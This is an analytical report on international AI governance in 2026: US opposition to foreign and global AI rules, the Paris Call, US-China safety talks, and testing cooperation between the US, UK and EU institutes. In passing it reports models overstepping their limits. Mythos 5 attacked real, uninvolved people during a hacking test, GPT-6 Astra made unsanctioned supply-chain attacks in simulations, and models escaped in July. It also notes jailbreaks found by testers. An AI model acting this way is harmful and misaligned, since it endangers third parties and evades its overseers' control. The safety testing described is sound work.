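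When USTR did propose new tariffs on Korea that month, it gave a different reason. The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) reports that USTR accused Korea and 13 other economies, including Japan and the EU, of building too much manufacturing capacity. The proposal would raise the rate on many Korean goods by up to 2.5 percentage points but keep it within the agreed 15% ceiling.

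USTR also warned that the Korean rate could rise to 25% if it found the talks and Korea's existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. Korea's trade surplus with the United States had passed $100 billion in ten months, so it has a lot to lose from a higher rate. But a Korean trade official said the government was not considering any abrupt change of policy. The industrial complaints concerned cars, semiconductors and petrochemicals, and USTR would probably value a concession on chip subsidies more than a lighter AI law.

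### What the US institute has done about foreign rules

The institute was given the task of guarding against foreign regulation in June 2025, after Vance's speech and the Mission's letter. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) took this as a sign that the administration wanted to spread its hands-off approach to other countries. In the 18 months since, there has been no documented case of the institute intervening against a particular foreign rule.

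NIST's list of the institute's news up to about June 2026 includes evaluations of Chinese models, research on AI agents, and agreements with the nonprofit OpenMined and the General Services Administration. The main entry about foreign governments covers the Network's agreement on test methods. In March, NIST said its next planned guidelines were on securing agents and on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

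The institute may have helped in private, for example by advising Greer before a meeting or raising American concerns with the EU AI Office at a Network event. But the known record of the American campaigns against European and Korean rules contains no example of a USTR complaint using its test results, or of the institute commenting publicly on a draft foreign rule or joining a trade delegation.

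The institute's expertise was of little use in most of those campaigns, because American officials were complaining about fines, discrimination and cost. A model's score on a hacking test can't show whether the EU fined Google too much for favoring its own services in search results, or whether Korea treats American platforms unfairly.

The institute had a better opportunity with the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter deals with model evaluations, the institute's specialty. But Lutnick announced the institute's new duty just five weeks before the Commission published the code. By then, most of the drafting was over, and the institute had just been reorganized. Its budget is also small for both testing models and persuading regulators around the world. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times as much.

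The institute also could not have done much about the late standards that helped delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. European standards bodies were writing those standards, and NIST has no vote in those bodies.

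## The United Nations, China and US opposition to global AI rules

American officials have pressed individual governments over their technology laws, and they also want to prevent international AI rules. They argue that no global body should govern AI and that each country should fit the technology into its own rules. The main international efforts so far are voluntary or still proposals, and the United States has taken part in several.

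| Effort | Date | American part |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Launched September 2025 | Voted against the panel's membership |
| Carolina Principles of the G20, a group of large economies | 2 September 2026 | Proposed them and hosted the meeting |
| US-China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | One of the two parties |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | Attended but did not sign |
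| UN secretary-general's proposed framework | 23 November 2026 | None; Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier |

### The UN panel and the call for a framework

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in September 2025. It is a forum where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss AI policy, and every country has a seat. A panel of 40 scientific experts gives it independent assessments of AI's risks and benefits. Guterres called the panel an "early warning system" in his launch speech, which appears in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. Neither body can make rules for companies or force them to hand over a model.

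One of the Dialogue's goals is to make national rules more compatible and reduce barriers, which should appeal to American exporters. The United States and Paraguay still voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

Guterres called on governments at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he asked member states only to begin discussing such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

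UN chief António Guterres suggested starting a global framework for AI risk with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He also wants countries to be able to test AI in their own conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Most UN members have no AI safety institute that could do this testing. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build the necessary skills, and a UN-supported training network already has 27 centers.

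A year is probably too short. The Network's ten members needed 15 months to agree on fairly general practices for evaluators, and the UN has 193 members. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so he can only advise his successor to make the framework a priority.

### What the Paris Call asks for

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November, partly by video. The leaders of Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five other countries took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

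The resulting Paris Call asks governments and developers to build a common way of evaluating AI risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It also asks them to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to create ways of shutting the models down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

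Six countries signed at first, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can enter a market. A developer that refused outside testing could then lose customers, and the Call would become the kind of foreign regulation that the US institute has a duty to guard against. But Macron can't impose that condition alone, because EU law largely determines which AI models companies may sell in France.

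The United States has not signed the Call but may still influence it, because the signers plan to use the Network's work on evaluation, and the Network's guidance draws heavily on the US institute's guidance. The Paris repository could therefore include American test methods even without American test results.

### What American officials say they want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has stated the American position most often. In September 2026 he wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". On 19 November, President Trump also told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges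 U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Kratsios said at a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Montreal in December 2025 that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver all of AI's benefits, because people need to trust the technology before they will use it. Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations* reports that the White House wanted rules for particular sectors, "tailored to each nation's priorities". Under that approach, a country's medical regulator would check an AI tool that reads X-rays and its banking regulator would check one that approves loans, so the country would not need a general AI law or a new AI agency.

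The Carolina Principles apply this approach to the G20. Kratsios and Lutnick presented them at a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had said beforehand that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every member endorsed the principles, including China and Russia. The G20's leaders were due to consider them at their summit in Florida in December.

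The principles are nonbinding and restrict new regulation less than Kratsios implied. He told the delegates that the signers had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI, according to The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. But MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the principles as favoring existing sector rules "where appropriate", with new regulation for whatever those rules can't address. The EU, a G20 member, can therefore keep its AI Act by arguing that no older law covered frontier models.

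The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) also calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Sovereignty is a good argument against a UN regulator but a poor one against EU or South Korean laws, which are themselves exercises of sovereignty. To persuade the European Commission to pause the AI Act, American officials need a different argument, such as cost or discrimination against American firms.

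The G20 may change course when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to put AI at the center of the group's discussions and advance international standards, and he has offered the UK institute's expertise for that work.

### Exports and standards as the American alternative

The United States also hopes to influence foreign rules by selling AI abroad. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of American companies can propose complete packages for foreign buyers that include chips, data systems, models, security and applications in fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

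The US institute leads the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which could supply common technical standards for some of these products. The initiative's work includes open protocols that let agents from different companies communicate, and research on agent security and how agents prove their identity. If companies build agents to those standards, foreign customers will receive the standards with the software.

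Suppose a country with no AI law buys an American AI package for its tax office. The agents that process refunds identify themselves to other software and record their actions in a format taken from an American-led standard. Two years later, the country's parliament decides that all AI agents must be identifiable and keep records. Its officials would probably adopt the format the tax office already uses, because writing a different one would mean paying to rebuild the system. American companies could then comply at almost no extra cost, while a competitor that used another format would have to change its product. American diplomats would not have needed to oppose the law.

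This approach is most promising in countries that have not yet written AI rules. In Europe, buyers can demand that American products meet the laws already in force. American exports can also spread European requirements to other countries through the Brussels effect.

Buyers also have to trust that the American supply will continue. If the tax office had depended on Anthropic's Fable 5 during the June shutdown, it would have had to process refunds some other way for 18 days. Chinese models with downloadable weights carry less of that risk, because a buyer who has a copy can keep running it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told reporters at the time of the Chapel Hill meeting that the progress of those models had made the administration feel more urgency about keeping other countries within "the American tech ecosystem".

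### What China offers

China's diplomats present their country as a partner for governments that feel left out of AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, its 2024 plan for building other countries' AI skills and its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai.

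Chinese officials talk mostly about development and "inclusiveness". That suits countries whose main worry is a shortage of computing power, training and money rather than a model escaping its test environment. These countries had already made progress at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, where the leaders' declaration linked AI to sustainable development and public digital infrastructure. The United States stayed away from the summit and did not join the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

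China is stricter about AI at home than its diplomacy suggests. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a government think tank's safety test that includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. If another country required such a test before a chatbot could go on sale, an American developer might have to change its model's answers about Taiwan or leave the market.

The China AI Safety and Development Association can connect Chinese researchers with foreign ones. But it has no role in enforcing China's rules, so foreign officials would have to take complaints about those rules elsewhere.

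China endorsed the Carolina Principles, but the competition continued. Nine days after the endorsement, a Chinese state news portal published a commentary by 申 (2026) titled *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* ("The 'Carolina Principles' hide America's self-interested calculations").

### Whether American absence leaves the field to China

Wong and Fedasiuk think the United States is making a mistake by avoiding international bodies, because countries that adopt Chinese standards would be easier for Chinese companies to sell in and more expensive for American ones. They want American officials to join the talks and shape the results instead of treating every international effort as a threat to sovereignty. The Atlantic Council made a similar argument after Johannesburg, warning that if the United States steps back, "others will step forward".

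Skeptics usually reply that there is little to miss, since these forums produce speeches and voluntary texts. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", though they expect it to improve China's reputation anyway. Events in 2026 mostly support the skeptics. The Paris Call has no deadline, the UN framework doesn't exist yet, and Head Topics calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

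The G20 agreement that the United States secured in Chapel Hill is no more binding than the Paris Call. Lutnick said it took an "enormous amount of work" to get every member to agree, work that would have gained the administration little if voluntary texts didn't matter. He evidently thought the wording could influence later laws. If so, wording that other countries agree on without the United States could also influence those laws.

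American officials have therefore taken part selectively. They did well at a meeting they hosted, were almost alone in the UN vote, and attended the Paris meeting without signing the Call. The greater risk for American companies may be in technical standards and government purchasing, where a voluntary text can become a condition of sale without much public debate. For instance, a ministry that has trained its staff on a Chinese test could write that test into its next contract. The US institute's work on standards is more useful against that risk than a speech against global governance.

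### Who represents each side in the US-China talks

The United States accepts direct talks with China on AI safety, led on the US side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was an early Chinese contact, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. Before the September round, The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) named Vice Premier He Lifeng as a possible leader of the Chinese side, with the more senior Ding Xuexiang as an alternative. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Bessent met He in New York and announced on 20 September that the two countries had established an AI dialogue.

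Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though their summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not say what counts as an incident. They met again in Shenzhen in November and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

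Neither government has publicly given its institute a role. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US institute specializes in such testing, so its staff may well have helped prepare the American side. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no details in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

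Earlier talks suggest that technical staff would help. Rush Doshi, who led the American side under President Biden, said those talks achieved little partly because Beijing sent its foreign ministry rather than a technical agency. The economic officials who now lead both sides have more political weight than the institutes, but they can't explain how a model escaped from a test.

A hotline can also go unanswered. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China's military did not take the US defense secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon crisis. Kimmel recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects and perhaps a working group. One subject could be what an alert has to contain. If agents built on a Chinese model broke into an American port's computers, the port's engineers would need to know which model the agents used, what they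 could reach and how to detect them.

The US institute could help American officials ask for that information and understand the answers, but its unflattering assessment of Kimi K3 would make it an awkward partner for the Chinese side. The Chinese association could discuss the technical details but could not order a Chinese developer to disclose them.

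## Coordination problems between the US institute and its foreign counterparts

The US institute would have trouble working with Chinese testers, and it has difficulty cooperating with friendly governments too. Its partners repeat some of its tests, and one partner enforces the kind of rules the institute has a duty to oppose. The US institute has far less money than its British counterpart and can't always share what it knows. Its partners can test unreleased American models only while the companies and the White House allow it.

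### Repeated testing

A government that doesn't fully trust another country's test results will want to run its own tests. Each new test adds work for the developer, whose staff have to set up secure access, explain how the model works and respond to the findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists three outside tests of hacking ability alone, one each by the US institute, the UK institute and a private firm called Irregular.

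Some repeated testing is useful, since the British and American tests of o1 in 2024 gave quite different impressions of the same model. The burden is manageable while testing is voluntary and few governments ask for it, but it would grow quickly if many governments made their own tests compulsory.

Suppose five governments each require a four-week test before release that occupies six of the developer's staff. Alternatively, one institute runs a more thorough test that takes six weeks and occupies eight staff, and the other four governments accept the result. Each of the four then adds a one-week, two-person check of local matters, such as whether the safeguards work in its language. The table uses these invented figures to compare the time and staff each approach requires.

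| Arrangement | Weeks before release | Developer's staff needed at once | Total staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate tests, one after another | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Five separate tests at the same time | 4 | 30 | 120 |
| One recognized test, then four local checks at the same time | 7 | 8 | 56 |

Recognition saves the developer 64 staff-weeks, slightly more than half of what five separate tests would take. But running the five tests simultaneously would finish three weeks sooner than recognition would allow. A large company in a hurry might prefer that if it could spare 30 people who know the unreleased model well. A small one probably couldn't, and would have to take the tests one after another over twenty weeks. That is a long time in this industry, where Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

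Mutual recognition would work only if the governments wanted roughly the same things tested. CSIS found that the American state laws and the European Code share their core duties but differ on which models and dangers they cover. Every government could use a test for help with biological weapons, but the EU AI Office would learn nothing from it about large-scale manipulation. The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. New York allows 72 hours, while California and the European Code set deadlines by the severity of the incident.

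The governments would also need comparable test methods, which the Network has begun to write, and a way to inspect each other's laboratories. Each regulator would need legal authority to rely on a foreign result. The governments would have to agree on how long a result stays valid, because a developer can change a model's safeguards the week after a test.

Chemical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and good laboratory practice, but each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the EU AI Office and the UK institute, includes a comparable option for AI, in which the two would align how they set and measure risk thresholds so that each could recognize the other's measurements.

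Recognizing each other's test results is a more realistic aim for governments than recognizing each other's approvals. Two governments can agree that a model solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether that makes it too dangerous to sell. The US institute has no power to approve anything, but it could still take part in an agreement to recognize test results.

### Conflicting duties

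The US institute is supposed to guard against burdensome foreign rules, and the EU AI Office enforces the most demanding ones. Suppose the US institute discovers a jailbreak that gets an American model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If it shared the finding, the AI Office could use it to protect Europeans, but could also ask the developer why its risk report had missed the flaw. The developer might then stop cooperating with the US institute.

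Sharing is also risky for the AI Office. If it found that a model was much less dangerous than feared, American trade officials could cite the finding as proof that European rules are unnecessary.

A simple game theory model shows how this fear can stop both offices from sharing. An office gains 3 points when it receives the other's finding. When it shares its own, it has a one-in-five chance of a dispute in which it loses 10 points, so it loses 2 points on average. The figures are illustrative. The first number in each cell is the US institute's payoff and the second is the AI Office's.

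| | AI Office shares | AI Office withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **US institute shares** | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| **US institute withholds** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The US institute and the AI Office face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI Office shares, the US institute gets 3 by withholding and 1 by sharing. If the AI Office withholds, the US institute gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. The US institute therefore does better by withholding in either case, and so does the AI Office. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 1 if both had shared.

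Real institutes deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each office shares until the other withholds, then stops sharing for good. If p is the chance of another exchange after each one, continued sharing at 1 point per exchange is worth 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). Withholding brings 3 points once and nothing afterward, so sharing is the better choice if p is greater than two-thirds. A partner will find it harder to count on the next exchange with an office that has lost three heads in about a year and whose work the White House can halt without warning.

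The two offices could also make sharing less risky by agreeing to keep shared findings out of disputes. If this reduced the chance of a damaging dispute from one in five to one in twenty, the expected loss from sharing would fall from 2 points to half a point. They would then need only a one-in-six chance of another exchange to make sharing worthwhile.

There is no known case of the two offices withholding findings from each other for this reason. The best evidence that the fear is real is that developers, according to RUSI, are reluctant to give the AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator.

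Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits that account. The UK institute had already tested the model when Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it in April 2026. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers. The choice of ENISA may reflect caution about the regulator, but the agency was also a natural choice for a model known mainly for its hacking ability.

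*Looking ahead* suggests that the European and British offices share results from their risk monitoring but leave out sensitive or proprietary information. It also allows for handling highly sensitive incidents separately, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That exception looks too broad after the escapes of July 2026, because foreign governments badly needed to hear about that kind of incident.

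A written rule on how each side may use a shared finding would probably help more. The AI Office could use an American finding to improve its own tests, but it would have to prove any breach of the AI Act with evidence it obtained itself. In return, the US institute would keep European findings out of trade disputes. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger to the public and the agreement of American trade officials, whom the institute can't bind.

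### Unequal capacity

One source puts the UK institute's funding at six times that of the US institute, and another puts it at eight times. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate used in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026).

Transformer puts American funding for 2026 at $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British budget of $88 million is 5.9 times as large, or "almost six times" in Transformer's words. The Associated Press counts only the appropriation, and its ratio of eight to one implies a British budget of about $80 million, slightly less than Mint's figure. Transformer's ratio is the better guide to what the two institutes can spend this year, and the Associated Press ratio is the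 better guide to the gap once the loan runs out.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About £66 million ($88 million) |
| Staff | About 30 | About 100 |
| Tests listed in the GPT-5.5 system card | Biology and hacking | Hacking |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None | Several |
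| Named as a tester of Mythos 5.2 before release | No | Yes |

The American staff figure is an estimate based on Transformer's report that the UK institute has more than three times as many people. SIIA's claim that the British had ten times the staff therefore seems too high. The UK institute also has more to spend per employee, roughly $880,000 compared with perhaps $500,000 at the US institute.

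The UK institute has found flaws that mattered to American companies. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. In 2026, a British team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT model. The institute has also moved into newer subjects, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on the institute's tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends (alignment) and how well people can monitor it.

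System cards are an imperfect measure of what an institute finds, because they contain only what the company chooses to publish. The GPT-5.5 card came out in April, before the White House told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments. The cards without American findings came out around the time of that instruction or later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK institute and two other outside testers, but the US institute may have tested the model without public credit. The lack of American findings in the table may therefore reflect secrecy as well as a lack of capacity.

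The difference in size between the US and British institutes still makes joint work harder. Testers often have only a few weeks between receiving a model and its release, and the US office, with about 30 people, can't staff many projects at once. If the British run five tests in that time and the Americans run one, the Americans can comment on the other four but can't check them. The British may also come to doubt that the extra meetings are worth the delay.

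More funding for the US institute is the obvious remedy. The $20 million a year in the AI Security and Innovation Act would reduce the British institute's funding advantage to a little over four to one, and the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act would put the US institute slightly ahead. In the meantime, the US institute could concentrate on tests that need American classified information and leave most jailbreak testing to the British. It would then have to rely on British results, as it would under mutual recognition.

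British capacity isn't guaranteed either. After the government abolished the institute's parent department in July, Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. Computer Weekly reports that he asked for assurances that the institute would maintain its momentum.

### Secrecy

An institute that wants to share its findings may not be free to. Suppose the National Security Agency discovers that a new model can break into a common brand of internet router. The finding is classified, so the US institute can't simply pass it on to South Korea's institute. The developer's testing agreement keeps the test transcripts confidential, and an export order bars the Korean institute from using the model to check the finding itself. Korean hospitals could then keep using the routers without knowing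 that the model can break into them.

Some of these restrictions affected the EU's request for access to Mythos. According to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, but the two sides then spent months negotiating its type and scope. The June export order complicated the talks further. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

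The US government also keeps some of its rules secret. The American scheme of June 2026 has a classified threshold, which RUSI contrasts with the published law that lets the AI Office demand access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September prominent organizations on the left and the right asked the Trump administration to publish its AI security framework. A foreign institute that doesn't know the threshold can't predict when American officials will ask a developer to hold a model back.

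The New York Times reports that the UK institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, and that developers don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which new models the institute had received before release, the government replied in a written answer that it doesn't give "a running commentary". Other members of the Network may therefore not know which models the UK institute has already tested.

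Governments and companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote a RUSI report on outside evaluators, warns that access to a model can expose a company's intellectual property, compromise the model or give state-sponsored hackers a way in. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes her as calling these risks "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Each additional institute with access gives hackers another possible target.

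The UK institute had a security failure in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people through software they relied on during a hacking test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found in later simulations that the model often decided, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated too. American officials could fairly ask about such a failure before letting a foreign institute test a powerful model. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own tests, so it isn't a good reason to exclude only foreign institutes.

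UK AISI has since shown a safer way to run some of these tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used other AI models to simulate the entire environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real computer. Simulation is less useful for measuring whether an attack would work on real equipment, since the simulator may get the details wrong.

Clearer public rules would help foreign partners plan. On 3 August, five US senators asked the administration what standards it uses to restrict access to AI models, which agencies decide, and how it will avoid disrupting allied users. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they request an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would suit the institutes, because partners could read the rules without seeing the intelligence behind a particular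 decision.

The institutes could agree in advance that each will tell the others at least which model it tested, what kind of danger it found, how serious it is and what people should do about it. They would withhold the details of an attack, as Canada's institute has recommended. The Korean hospitals would then learn that they should update their routers, but not how the model breaks into them. American intelligence officials would have to approve this arrangement for classified findings, and they may prefer to decide case by case.

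### Dependence on American consent

Most frontier developers are American, and the UK institute tests their models under voluntary agreements. Mythos 5.1 was withheld from the British, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it. Semafor reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in the future.

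After Britain regained access in October, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Few other countries could repeat that approach. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not promise that the access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", he said, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

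Voluntary access also gives the institute no say over whether a company releases a model. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, one member pointed out that the institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member wanted the institute to have legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not agree and said existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their own sectors.

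A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would protect the UK institute against companies that refuse to cooperate, but not against an American export order, which companies would have to obey. It could also make developers as wary of the institute as they are of the AI Office.

The British government wants more leverage. It told the Lords that it was investing £500 million in British AI firms and £1.1 billion in AI hardware, hoping to supply technology that other countries can't do without. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK also plans to build a British frontier model. Such investments may give Britain something to bargain with, but the institute could not learn what an American model can do by studying a British one, however good.

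A written agreement between the US and UK governments would deal with the problem more directly. It could set a maximum time for the American review, perhaps 14 days, after which the UK institute would get the model unless the White House gave a reason for refusing. British officials would then know whom to ask and how long to wait.

### Which institute is more useful to American developers

The UK institute has long tried to stay close to American companies. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to work more closely with developers and the US institute. It had just over 30 staff in London at the time. By 2026 it could offer a developer more testers than the US institute, a long record of finding flaws, and no threat of fines. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain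 was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines.

The UK institute has probably become more useful than the US institute for a company that wants to find a model's weaknesses before criminals do. The US institute is still the better contact for classified testing and for reaching other American agencies. Neither can promise a company that the White House will not intervene in a model's release, but the US institute is part of the government that would make that decision. Many developers have good reason to work with both.

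The lack of public American test results weakens US influence over the evidence that foreign regulators see. On 28 September, the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. European officials can read that report, and American diplomats who want lighter rules would have to respond without public American results to cite.

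Washington can still decide whether Britain sees a new model. But using that power gives allies a reason to depend less on American technology. RUSI argues that the June shutdown strengthened the case for home-grown models in Europe, and the five senators warned that customers and governments abroad might turn to Chinese ones. The US institute would have little influence over how a Chinese developer tested its models, and foreign governments that used them would have less need of American test results.
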